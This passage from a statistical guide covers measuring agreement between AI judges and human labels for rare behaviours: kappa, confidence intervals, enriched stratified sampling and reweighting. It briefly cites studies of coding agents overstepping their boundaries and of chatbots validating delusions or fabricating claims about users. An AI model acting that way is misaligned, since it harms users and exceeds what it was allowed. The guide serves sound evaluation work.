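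Some statisticians see no paradox in kappa's dependence on prevalence. Vach defended it in the 2005 paper *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Erdmann and colleagues find the idea of chance agreement too ambiguous to give a meaningful zero point, but they show that kappa can be interpreted more clearly as the share of the variation in labels that comes from real differences between items. When nearly every item is negative, there is little real variation, so a few errors can account for most of the variation in labels.

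A low kappa can also have practical consequences. Thompson and Walter, in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* (1988), relate kappa to how much labelling errors weaken a measured association, and conclude that in some circumstances kappa indicates whether the association is unbiased. With the classifier in the prevalence table, doubling the true rate from 1% to 2% would raise the flag rate only from 2.9% to 3.8%.

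Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996) warns in *The Meaning of Kappa* that naive use of kappa can also greatly overstate chance-corrected agreement, and that the right coefficient depends on how the observations were made.

A low kappa for a rare behaviour usually means that one labeller's positives poorly predict the other's. It doesn't show that these labellers make more errors per item than labellers with a higher kappa elsewhere. When the sample has only a few positives, a low kappa may be mostly noise.

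### Does kappa handle class imbalance?

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots reply to users who show signs of psychosis. The researchers collected replies from four models to 16 prompts and applied seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Two people independently made all 448 judgments, with a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their disagreements to produce consensus labels. Against these labels, three language model judges had kappas of 0.75 (Gemini), 0.68 (Qwen) and 0.56 (Kimi), and a majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74.

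The researchers expected mostly negative judgments and chose kappa over F1 because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". This is true in the limited sense that a judge that always answered "no" would have high raw agreement but a kappa of 0. However, its F1 would also be 0. F1 is the same quantity as positive agreement, and kappa approaches it as the number of shared negatives grows, so the two measures nearly coincide when positives are rare. For the classifier in the prevalence table, F1 is 0.46 at a prevalence of 1% and 0.08 at 0.1%, the same as kappa to two decimal places. Kappa has a clear advantage over F1 when positives are common, because a judge that always answers "yes" can then have a high F1.

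Another problem is that combining criteria with different prevalences into one kappa can inflate it. Suppose people answer "yes" 90% of the time on one criterion and 10% of the time on another. A judge that matches these rates but answers at random within each criterion has a kappa of 0 on both. If evaluators pool equal numbers of judgments from the two, kappa rises to 0.64, because matching the different rates now counts as agreement beyond chance. Reese and colleagues also report the criteria separately, which avoids this. The vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that embellishment is harder to define. Differences in prevalence may also explain part of the gap, and each kappa is based on only 64 replies.

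Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* that a near-zero kappa can reveal a real failure. Three language models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers recommended laboratory tests or a specialist, and few of the answers recommended either.

| Pair of judges | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 |
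| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 |

These figures are consistent with Llama having found no positives. In that case, OLMo must have marked 2.42% of the answers positive and Qwen 3.78%. With those rates and 96.24% agreement, kappa for OLMo and Qwen is 0.375, which matches the reported value, and the two shared about half of OLMo's positives. Kappa ranks the pairs more usefully here than raw agreement or AC1 does. Llama and OLMo had the highest raw agreement of any pair although they shared no positives, and their AC1 would also be higher than that of OLMo and Qwen (0.98 against 0.96).

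A kappa of zero does not show why agreement was no better than chance. Llama and OLMo also had a kappa of 0.000 on whether the answer recommended managing symptoms at home, but their raw agreement was only 31% because Llama marked nearly every answer positive.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their boundaries, kappa between a Gemini 3 Flash judge and human labels ranged from 0.85 for reading files to −0.01 for changing the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values to the rarity of those two violations. That explanation is probably right, but it doesn't make the judge reliable. In a sample of 100, kappa is −0.01 if the judge and the person each flag one output but not the same one, and −0.02 if they each flag two with none in common. High raw agreement on the remaining outputs can't show that the judge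 would recognise a violation. Rarity also doesn't clearly explain the judge's kappa of 0.37 on instruction following, which the paper doesn't list among the sparse categories.

### Confidence intervals and the number of positives

Kappa computed from a sample is only an estimate, and it can be very imprecise even when the sample looks large. The balanced sample at the start of this section and the rare sample both have 100 items and 90% agreement. By the standard large-sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced sample and from 0.16 to 0.73 for the rare one.

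Kappa for a rare behaviour depends heavily on a few items. If two of the shared positives had been disagreements, kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.76 in the balanced sample and from 0.44 to 0.27 in the rare one. The effect is even larger when two labellers agree on all 100 items and mark only one positive. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example of this kind in which changing a single label lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. If the changed label is on the only positive item, kappa falls to 0.

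Adding more easy negatives barely narrows the interval for kappa. Suppose the team with the rare sample labels another 900 outputs, and both labellers mark them all negative. The sample is now ten times as large, but it still has five shared positives and ten disagreements. The interval runs from 0.22 to 0.77, almost as wide as before.

Erdmann and colleagues simulated kappa for two labellers with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, each labelling 100 items. The standard error was 0.03 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.07 at 10% and 0.30 at 1%. Doubling the sample to 200 items at 1% prevalence reduced the standard error only to 0.22. A 95% interval usually extends about two standard errors in each direction, so both estimates at 1% prevalence would be nearly useless.

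*The As-If Machine* (2026) used a language model to code open-ended responses. In a random sample of 100 responses, each rater found between 9 and 13 positives. Kappa was 0.71 (interval 0.39 to 0.93) between the model and one of the human raters, and 0.80 (interval 0.56 to 0.96) between the two human raters. The sample was too small to show whether the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

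The study calculated these intervals with a bootstrap. The computer draws 100 responses at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method is easy to apply to any coefficient, but it can fail for very rare behaviours. If a judge never flags anything in the original sample, it won't flag anything in a resample either, so every kappa that can be calculated is 0. The interval then has no width, although the evaluators have learned very little about how the judge would handle real cases.

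Reese and colleagues' 64 replies came from only 16 prompts, and a judge may make the same mistake on several replies to one prompt. Treating the replies as independent would therefore probably make the interval too narrow. Evaluators can instead resample whole prompts, keeping all the replies to each prompt together.

### Verbal bands and cut-offs

Many papers translate kappa into words using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no evidence for these boundaries, which they acknowledged were arbitrary.

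Other scales use different words for the same values. The Gemini judge's kappa of 0.75 in Reese and colleagues is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale and "excellent" on one by Fleiss and colleagues. *AdversaBench* (2026), a method for finding prompts that make language models fail, calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate". Small differences can also change the label near a boundary between categories. Reese and colleagues describe their human raters' agreement, a kappa of 0.80, as "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another.

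Applying the Landis and Koch bands to a coefficient other than kappa is harder to justify. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well models locate events in videos, uses AC1 because most of its quality checks had the same result, and interprets an AC1 of 0.879 with those bands. In the rare sample at the start of this section, the same labels would count as "moderate" agreement on kappa and "almost perfect" agreement on AC1.

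Some studies use cut-offs to decide whether a classifier is good enough. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which evaluates the realism of simulated legal behaviour, treats a PABAK of at least 0.70 as strong agreement between judge and humans. It accepts values between 0.60 and 0.69 only if another chance-corrected measure supports them. For a yes-or-no label, a PABAK of 0.70 means 85% raw agreement. A judge that never flags anything would reach 0.70 if the behaviour occurred in at most 15% of the sample.

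A kappa cut-off would exclude that judge but could also exclude a useful one. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) proposes a scale for deciding whether a language model can replace a human coder, and labels kappas from 0 to 0.2 "unusable". The classifier in the prevalence table falls in this range when 0.1% of outputs are positive. It could not replace a human coder at that prevalence, but it could reduce 100,000 outputs to about 2,090 for people to review while keeping 90 of the 100 real cases.

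Kappa also can't distinguish false alarms from misses, because swapping the classifier's labels with the reference labels leaves it unchanged. For example, two classifiers might each be tested on a separate sample of 1,000 outputs.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0 |
| Missed cases | 0 | 20 |
| Correct negatives | 960 | 960 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 50% |
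| Precision | 50% | 100% |
| True prevalence | 2% | 4% |
| Flag rate | 4% | 2% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Classifier A's flag rate is twice the true rate, and Classifier B's is half of it. AC1, Scott's pi and PABAK are also identical for the two, so no cut-off on these coefficients can separate them. A company that published B's flag rate would report half the true rate of the behaviour, even though B's agreement is substantial on the Landis and Koch scale.

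### What to report beside kappa

The four counts in the two-by-two table are the most useful addition, because readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from them. Readers also need to know how the sample was drawn, because kappa depends on the prevalence in the sample. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality for medical AI, recommends reporting percent agreement and a confidence interval with kappa, and adding other measures when the categories are unbalanced. A paper should report an undefined coefficient as undefined, not as zero.

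When two people label the same items and neither is the reference, positive and negative agreement can show whether they disagree mainly about the rare cases. To compare their agreement with the classifier's, evaluators need the same coefficient on the same items. They should also calculate it for the label they will publish. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, two language model coders had a kappa of 0.715 on one component of the label but 0.37 on the final label, which combined four components.

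When the reference labels are good enough to treat as correct, Erdmann and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity instead of kappa. Precision is worth adding because it shows what share of flagged cases in the sampled population are correctly flagged. Studies that prefer AC1 can still report misses directly. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because relevant papers are rare, but also counts the relevant papers that each model wrongly excluded, since a later stage would usually catch irrelevant papers that were wrongly included.

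Each of these rates needs its own confidence interval. In the *CheckerBench* table, kappa is 0.86 and the judge missed 2 of 23 positives. The 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 73% to 98%, so the judge could be missing more than a quarter of the defects.

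## Drawing a sample rich in disagreements

*CheckerBench* had just 23 positives, so it could estimate its judge's sensitivity only roughly. Evaluators can learn more from the same number of labels by choosing items a classifier is likely to get wrong, as long as they record how they chose those items.

Suppose a company wants to validate classifier A, which looks for a rare behaviour in 100,000 conversations. The company runs a second classifier, B, on the same conversations and groups them by the two classifiers' outputs. Each group is a stratum, a part of the traffic that evaluators define before labelling and sample at a known rate. The company then has people label 400 of the conversations.

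| Stratum | Conversations | Labelled | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 97,000 | 100 | 1 in 970 |
| Both positive | 1,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Only A positive | 1,200 | 120 | 1 in 10 |
| Only B positive | 800 | 80 | 1 in 10 |
| Total | 100,000 | 400 | |

A flags 2.2% of these conversations and B flags 1.8%. They agree on 98%, with a kappa of 0.49. The 2,000 conversations they disagree on make up 2% of the traffic but half of the sample, so the sample is disagreement-enriched.

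### Why contested items are worth more per label

When classifiers A and B disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong, and a correct reference label shows which. When they agree, a reference label reveals an error only if both are wrong, which should be much less common. If 1 in 1,000 of the conversations that both classifiers label negative shows the behaviour, labelling 100 of them has about a 90% chance of finding no case. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain about eight disagreements, compared with 200 in the enriched sample.

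Disputes also determine which classifier is more accurate, because wherever A and B agree, they are both right or both wrong. If A is right in 1,100 of the 2,000 disputes, it makes 200 fewer errors than B across all the traffic. The disputes alone aren't enough to calculate either classifier's total errors, because the total also includes the errors they share.

Evaluators can enrich a sample with contested items in at least four ways, including selecting items on which classifiers disagree. Each method leaves some errors nearly unmeasured.

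| Design | Measures well | Leaves nearly unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Balance by the classifier's verdict | False alarms, and so precision | Missed cases, if the behaviour is rare |
| Over-sample middling scores | Both kinds of error near the cut-off | Confident errors of both kinds |
| Over-sample disputes between two classifiers | False alarms that B rejects and missed cases that B catches | Errors that A and B share |
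| Choose items on which people differ | How the classifier treats ambiguous items | Both error rates on clear items |

### Balancing by the classifier's verdict

The simplest design samples equal numbers of items that the classifier flags and doesn't flag. Half of the labels then go to flagged items, which gives a good estimate of precision. The other half has to represent the unflagged items, which make up nearly all of the traffic.

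Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, used a version with four classes. They studied what chatbots claim about their users, and used Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge to classify 143,616 claims as grounded in what the user had said, reasonable to infer, stereotyped or fabricated. They drew 100 claims from each class and shuffled them, and one person labelled them all without seeing the judge's labels. The person agreed with the judge on 99 of the grounded claims, 79 of the reasonable ones, 85 of the stereotyped ones and 96 of the fabricated ones. These figures estimate the judge's precision for each class, and they are comparable because each comes from 100 labels.

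The design also shows where this judge misses over-inference, which Sun and colleagues define as any stereotyped or fabricated claim. The judge missed 14 such claims, all among the 100 it had called reasonable. The paper's recall of 84% for fabricated claims is harder to interpret because it depends on the equal class sizes. Stereotyped claims, for example, were a quarter of the sample but only about a tenth of all claims.

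About 42% of claims in this study involve over-inference, so labelling 200 claims that the judge had accepted was enough to reveal some misses. If only 1 in 1,000 accepted claims had been a miss, a sample of 200 would have contained none about 82% of the time.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller, balanced sample to test a classifier that marks messages to a chatbot as collaborative or directive. The sample contained 100 of the study's 3,171 messages, spread evenly over the classifier's two labels and the study's three tasks, so that easy agreement on one dominant label or task would not inflate the result. Three people labelled the messages, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.506, but kappa between the classifier and their majority vote was only 0.269. Because the classifier's labels were evenly split, the agreement expected by chance was 50%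 however the people voted, so a kappa of 0.269 means that the classifier matched the majority on about 63% of the messages. The balanced design made the classifier's weakness easy to recognise, but the sample was too small to show which task was hardest, because the separate kappas for the three tasks, which run from 0.199 to 0.395, each come from only 32 to 34 messages.

Adding positives can also make agreement look better than it would be on real traffic. *The As-If Machine* enriched its validation sample of 200 responses because the language model had marked only 10.3% of all responses positive. Kappa between the model and one human rater was 0.91 on the full sample but 0.71 on the 100 random responses. Readers can see the difference because the study reported the random responses separately, which is an easy precaution.

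*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its validation items across nine models and the judge's score levels, so that the model with the most borderline answers would not dominate the test. The paper notes that its statistics describe the judge's reliability on this sample, not the judge's average agreement over the raw output.

### Over-sampling middling scores

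Some classifiers return a score between 0 and 1, and developers choose a cut-off above which an item counts as positive. Evaluators can label more of the items that scored near the cut-off. These labels are useful for tuning because they show what would happen if the developers moved the cut-off slightly. If a classifier gives only a verdict, evaluators can run it several times and look for items on which its verdicts differ.

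A sample of middling scores misses cases where the classifier is confidently wrong. If a judge gives a very low score to every example of one kind of deception, none of them will enter the sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, measured how far language models' stated confidence in their own answers departs from their accuracy. All eight models tested on a set of questions with images were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points. Similar errors seem likely in a judge's scores, although scoring another model's output is not the same as stating confidence in an answer. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that a sample guided by a judge's scores can give a less accurate estimate than a proportional one when human labels vary on items with confident scores.

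### Over-sampling disputes between classifiers

A second classifier can reveal some of these confident errors, because it may flag a conversation that the first scored very low. In the company's sample, the 80 conversations that only B flagged are the most likely place to find cases that A missed. The design can't reveal much about cases that both missed, which are among the 97,000 conversations that neither flagged.

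A sample that contains only disagreements is even more limited. Two classifiers' accuracies on it always add up to 100%, so if A is right on 60% of the disagreements, B is right on 40%, however accurate both are on ordinary traffic.

In *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning*, Bhagat, Shihab and Wood (2025) used a related design to look for errors in police records. They trained five models to tell from an officer's written account whether a crash in Iowa was related to an intersection. They then drew 100 accounts on which at least one model contradicted the recorded label. Four experts labelled these without seeing the record or the models' output.

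The best model agreed with the records on 88% of crashes in the full test but on only 58% of this sample. An account could enter the sample only if at least one model had contradicted the record, so the drop doesn't mean the model fails on 42% of crashes. The experts matched the record on 56% to 70% of the accounts and each other on 60% to 74%. This suggests the models had picked out accounts that were wrongly recorded or hard to classify. But no expert read an account on which every model agreed with the record, so the study can't show how many of Iowa's crash records are wrong.

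Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that the sample represents the disagreements, not all crashes, but they still treat one model's slightly negative kappas with the experts as a sign that its predictions align poorly with expert judgment. That model matched the records on 87% of crashes in the full test, and selecting for disagreements may explain much of the difference.

The experts' agreement with each other was low, so a team that enriches its sample with contested items should also budget for several labellers and some adjudication.

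### Choosing items on which people differ

Evaluators can also select the items on which human labellers disagreed, as Nakamura and colleagues did when they separated ambiguous texts from clear ones. These items show where the rubric needs revision and whether the classifier tends to answer "yes" or "no" when people are divided. They are poorly suited to estimating sensitivity or specificity, because it is unclear which of them are truly positive.

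Finding items that two people label differently also takes a lot of labelling. If they differ on 5% of items, a team has to label 2,000 items twice to collect 100 disagreements. So it is usually better to take these items from a pilot, use them to revise the rubric, and draw the validation sample by one of the other designs.

### Choosing the second classifier

B is useful to the extent that it fails on different items from A. A model from another developer is a better choice than A's model with a reworded prompt, which is easy to set up but will probably make many of the same mistakes. If only one model is available, the second prompt should approach the task differently, for instance by asking for a list of suspicious passages before the verdict.

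The crash study gives some evidence that similar models make similar mistakes. It sorted each model's errors into five types and compared the distributions. These did not differ significantly between two models built on BERT, an older language model, or between two conventional machine-learning models. The conventional models failed more often when an account only implied an intersection, and the BERT models on phrases such as "near the intersection". Pairing one model of each kind would probably expose more errors than pairing two of the same kind, though models can make the same types of error on different items.

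B doesn't have to be more accurate than A. Flagging too much can even help, because each extra real case B catches moves one of A's misses out of the agreed negatives and into a small stratum. But if B flagged 20,000 conversations, at least 17,800 of them would be ones A had not flagged. Most of these would be false alarms, and 80 labels would again be too few to find many of A's misses.

### Drawing the sample

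The company should finish both classifiers before it forms the strata, because any later change to a prompt can move conversations between strata. It then runs both on all 100,000 conversations and saves the verdicts. If B is too expensive to run on everything, the company can run both on a large random subset and draw the sample from that.

Very small strata can be merged with a neighbouring stratum. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* did this for a score that its judge had given on only about two tasks.

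The next step, before anyone labels the conversations, is to decide how many to draw from each stratum. A team that keeps drawing from a stratum until it has found enough errors will tend to overstate the error rate there. Some statistical methods use a first batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest, but they complicate the analysis. Liu and colleagues tested one such method on 19 question-answering systems, and for 17 of them it gave a more accurate estimate than fixing the numbers in advance. However, 95% confidence intervals that treated all the labels as an ordinary sample contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On data about human preferences, the method helped in only one of eight configurations.

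Within each stratum, a program should choose the conversations at random, and the team should store each conversation's chance of selection with its label. The sampling weight is the inverse of that chance. Each labelled agreed negative stands for 970 conversations, and every other labelled conversation stands for 10.

Labellers should receive the 400 conversations unmarked and in random order, since a batch of nothing but disputes would give its stratum away.

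Every stratum needs some labels, even the one that looks easy. Choi and colleagues calculate what labels can establish without assumptions about the unlabelled items. In a stratum with no labels, the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the company skipped the agreed negatives, the rate would be unknown for 97% of its traffic. One label is enough in each stratum to calculate an overall estimate, but estimating its uncertainty from the sample takes at least two per stratum.

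### Dividing the labels between strata

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the traffic. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, instead minimises the variance of the estimated overall rate for a fixed number of labels:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

Here n is the total number of labels, n_h is the number given to stratum h, N_h is the number of items in that stratum, and S_h is the standard deviation of their labels. The sum in the denominator runs over all strata. For a yes-or-no label, S_h is √(p_h(1 − p_h)), where p_h is the share of items in the stratum that show the behaviour. S_h is largest, at 0.5, when half of the items show the behaviour, and it is 0 when all or none of them do. A stratum therefore gets more labels if it is large or if its items are mixed.

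The formula needs each p_h, which the company has to guess before labelling. The table below uses one set of guesses, which imply that about 2% of all conversations show the behaviour.

| Stratum | Guessed share positive | Proportional | Neyman | Enriched sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both negative | 0.1% | 388 | 281 | 100 |
| Both positive | 90% | 4 | 27 | 100 |
| Only A positive | 50% | 5 | 55 | 120 |
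| Only B positive | 50% | 3 | 37 | 80 |
| Standard error of the overall rate | | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

All three allocations improve on a simple random sample of 400, which would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Neyman allocation still assigns 70% of the labels to the agreed negatives, because that stratum is so large that even a tiny share of positives in it matters. If the company expected about two real cases among all 97,000, Neyman allocation would assign the agreed negatives only 100 labels.

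The enriched sample is therefore not optimal for estimating the overall rate, but it is better for studying the disagreements. With 120 labels on the conversations that only A flagged, the company can estimate how often A is right about them to within about 9 percentage points. The Neyman sample would give a margin of about 13 points, and the proportional sample has only five labels on these conversations.

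The enriched sample's precision also depends more on correctly guessing how often agreed negatives show the behaviour. If 1% of them did instead of 0.1%, the sample's standard error for the overall rate would rise to about 1.0 percentage point, compared with about 0.6 for each of the other two samples. The number of agreed negatives to label depends on how rare a miss the company needs to rule out.

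Published comparisons support simpler allocations than this example might suggest. Choi and colleagues estimated a language model's accuracy on exam questions from 200 labels, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers per stratum, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Neyman allocation was only slightly better than proportional allocation even though they calculated it from the true answers. Equal numbers did badly because most answers fell into a few large strata. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional allocation across strata that group items with similar scores.

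Both studies mostly estimate averages far from 0% and 100%, where the strata differ less in S_h and Neyman allocation helps less. For a rare behaviour, proportional allocation assigns only about 12 of 400 labels to conversations that either classifier flagged. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that unequal sampling saves most when a judge predicts human ratings well in some strata and poorly in others.

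### Choosing a typical sample instead

Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use disagreement between models for nearly the opposite purpose. They want a small set of items on which the judge agrees with people about as much as it would if people labelled everything. Other language models stand in for people while the set is chosen. The method draws 20 random subsets, measures the judge's agreement with the other models on each, and keeps the subset where that agreement is closest to its value on the full pool. People then label only that subset.

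The researchers tested this with 5 to 50 labels on ratings of summaries, stories and medical texts. On average, the method's estimate of agreement was 18.7% closer to the true value than the estimate from random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. The gain was smaller for Krippendorff's alpha, at 9.1%. In individual trials, the method beat random selection only 54% of the time, so a team that uses it once may not benefit.

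Metric Match is a reasonable choice for a team that wants to check cheaply whether a judge's overall agreement passes a threshold. It is less suitable for finding a classifier's errors on a rare behaviour, because a typical set of 50 conversations from the company's traffic would contain about one dispute.

Unell and colleagues also report that Metric Match beat stratified sampling. For the stratified samples, they drew equal numbers of items from each level of the judge's scores, and they calculated agreement without weighting the items to match the full pool. The difference in performance therefore reflects the error from leaving out the weights as well as any advantage of Metric Match.

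## Reading and reweighting the results of an enriched sample

The company in the last example has reference labels for its 400 conversations. Suppose that the labels are right and that the behaviour occurs in 90% of the conversations that both classifiers flag, 40% of those that only A flags, 50% of those that only B flags and 0.1% of those that neither flags. If the company calculates A's statistics from the unweighted sample, it gets a kappa of 0.40 and a specificity of 63%. Across all 100,000 conversations, A has a kappa of 0.67 and a specificity of 99.2%.

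### Two tables for one classifier

The shares above determine what the sample will contain on average. For example, A flagged none of the 80 conversations in the "only B" stratum, so the 40 positives there are A's misses and the other 40 are its correct negatives.

| Stratum | Labelled | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | Correct negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
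| Only A positive | 120 | 48 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B positive | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Both negative | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 |
| Total, rounded | 400 | 138 | 82 | 40 | 140 |

A agrees with the reference labels on 278 of the 400 conversations, or 69.5%. It flags 55% of the sample, and 44.5% of the sample is truly positive, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.55 × 0.445 + 0.45 × 0.555, or 0.4945. Kappa is (0.695 − 0.4945) / (1 − 0.4945), which is 0.40.

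Applying the same shares to the full strata gives the table for all traffic. A has 900 + 480 = 1,380 correct flags, 100 + 720 = 820 false alarms and 400 + 97 = 497 missed cases. The other 97,303 conversations are correct negatives. Observed agreement is now 0.9868 and expected agreement is 0.9601, so kappa is 0.0268 / 0.0399, or 0.67.

| | Sample as labelled | All traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 44.5% | 1.9% |
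| Flag rate | 55.0% | 2.2% |
| Raw agreement | 69.5% | 98.7% |
| Precision | 62.7% | 62.7% |
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Specificity | 63.1% | 99.2% |
| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Specificity changes most because the sample contains one in ten of A's false alarms but only about one in 700 of its correct negatives. If the company applied the sample's unweighted specificity to its traffic, it would expect about 36,000 false alarms instead of 820.

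On the 200 disputed conversations alone, A's kappa would be −0.09.

### What each way of sampling preserves

Each rate in the two-by-two table is a share of one group. Sensitivity, for example, is the share of truly positive items that the classifier labels positive. *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies* explains these rates for medical records. A sample gives the right rate, apart from chance error, if every item in the relevant group was equally likely to be sampled.

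Sampling by true class therefore preserves sensitivity and specificity. If the company could draw 200 true positives and 200 true negatives at random, it would still measure sensitivity at about 73.5% and specificity at about 99.2%. But A's precision would appear to be 99%, because true negatives would make up half of the sample instead of 98%. Teams can seldom draw such a sample, since they would need the true labels first. They may instead use known cases, such as conversations that users complained about. These are likely to be more blatant than the average case, which would make the measured sensitivity too high.

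Sampling by the classifier's verdict preserves precision and the share of unflagged items that are truly negative, but it can badly distort sensitivity. Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms*, give the example of an algorithm that searches 1,100 patients' records for a disease and flags 100 patients. Reviewers check the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients.

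| | Disease | No disease | Total checked | Total in the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 47 | 50 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 94% (49 of 52) among the checked patients, but the corrected figure is 62% (98 of 158). The three misses were found by checking 50 of the 1,000 unflagged patients, so they represent about 60 misses in the cohort, while the 49 correct flags represent only 98. The correction raises specificity from 97.9% to 99.8%. The paper gives the cohort's corrected prevalence as 9.1%, but that is the share of patients the algorithm flagged. The paper's rebuilt table implies 158 cases among 1,100 patients, or 14.4%.

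Sampling by disagreement preserves the share of positives within each stratum if the company draws at random there, but it does not in general preserve sensitivity or specificity.

| Items sampled by | Rates preserved | Rates that usually change |
|---|---|---|
| True class | Sensitivity, specificity | Precision, flag rate, kappa |
| The classifier's verdict | Precision, share of unflagged items that are truly negative | Sensitivity, specificity, kappa |
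| Disagreement between classifiers | Share of positives within each stratum | All of the classifier's overall rates |

The company's sample gave the right precision for A only because it included one in ten conversations from each of the two strata that A flags. If it had instead labelled 200 conversations that only A flagged and 20 that both classifiers flagged, the unweighted precision would have been 98 out of 220, or 45%.

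### Is kappa on hard cases a lower bound?

If a classifier makes more errors in the strata that evaluators over-sample, its raw agreement on the enriched sample is a lower bound on its agreement in ordinary traffic, because restoring those strata to their true share can only raise agreement. This reasoning does not extend to kappa, so a modest kappa from an enriched sample is not necessarily a lower bound.

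It doesn't always work for kappa, because moving from the sample to traffic also changes the agreement expected by chance. Kappa's formula can be rearranged to show this:

1 − κ = (1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Reweighting the enriched sample to match traffic in which the behaviour is rare usually lowers both. Kappa rises only if observed disagreement falls by the larger factor.

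In another example, a different classifier, C, also runs on 100,000 conversations. Of these, 1,000 are hard, and half of those show the behaviour. C correctly labels 85% of the hard positives and 85% of the hard negatives. The other 99,000 conversations are easy negatives, and C correctly labels 98% of them.

| | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, enriched sample | 30.50% | 50.55% | 0.40 |
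| A, all traffic | 1.32% | 3.99% | 0.67 |
| C, hard cases only | 15.00% | 50.00% | 0.70 |
| C, all traffic | 2.13% | 2.96% | 0.28 |

C's kappa falls from 0.70 on the hard conversations to 0.28 across all traffic, even though C is much more accurate on the easy conversations. The hard conversations are evenly split between positives and negatives, which raises kappa. In traffic, the 1,980 false alarms on easy conversations far outnumber the 425 correct flags.

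A can't have this problem, because every conversation it flags is in one of the well-sampled strata. Among the agreed negatives, its only possible errors are missed cases. For A's kappa in traffic to fall below 0.40, nearly 3% of those 97,000 conversations would have to show the behaviour, and a random 100 of them would then contain no positives only about 6% of the time. If the company finds none in its 100 labels, it has reasonable evidence that this kappa is at least 0.40. Labelling more disputed conversations couldn't provide this evidence, because it depends on how common the behaviour is among the agreed negatives.

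Kappa can also be lower on ordinary traffic than on an enriched sample. In *The As-If Machine*, it was lower on the random responses, even though raw agreement on them was still between 93% and 96%. The paper warns that choosing cases by the model's own label can inflate agreement with the model, which might explain the difference. The difference could also be due to chance, because the intervals for the two samples overlap.

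Evaluators should also avoid assuming that rare cases are hard. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studied chatbots' replies to users with suicidal thoughts. To check its judge against a human coder, the study sampled 32 replies from each of three groups in which the judge had recorded an uncommon behaviour, such as advice to put dangerous items out of reach, and 15 replies from the rest. The paper describes this sample as enriched for difficult cases, but the design ensures only that it contains more replies with uncommon codes, some of which may be easy to recognise. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, most of the disagreements between judges and people occurred in runs with exceptionally long logs, so log length may be a better guide to difficulty there than the rarity of the violation.

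The chatbot study analysed only the codes with a kappa above 0.60. It dropped the code for the type of person or service named in a referral (0.54) and the code for whether the reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot (0.28). Those kappas describe the enriched sample, so weighting the labels to match all replies might have moved a code near the cut-off to the other side of it.

### Weighting the labels back to traffic

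The company doesn't know the true share of positives in each stratum, but it can estimate the traffic table from its labels and the recorded chances of selection. The usual method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952.

Let *x* be 1 if A misses conversation *i* and 0 otherwise, and let π be the conversation's chance of entering the sample. The estimated number of misses in all traffic is

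X̂ = Σ x_i / π_i

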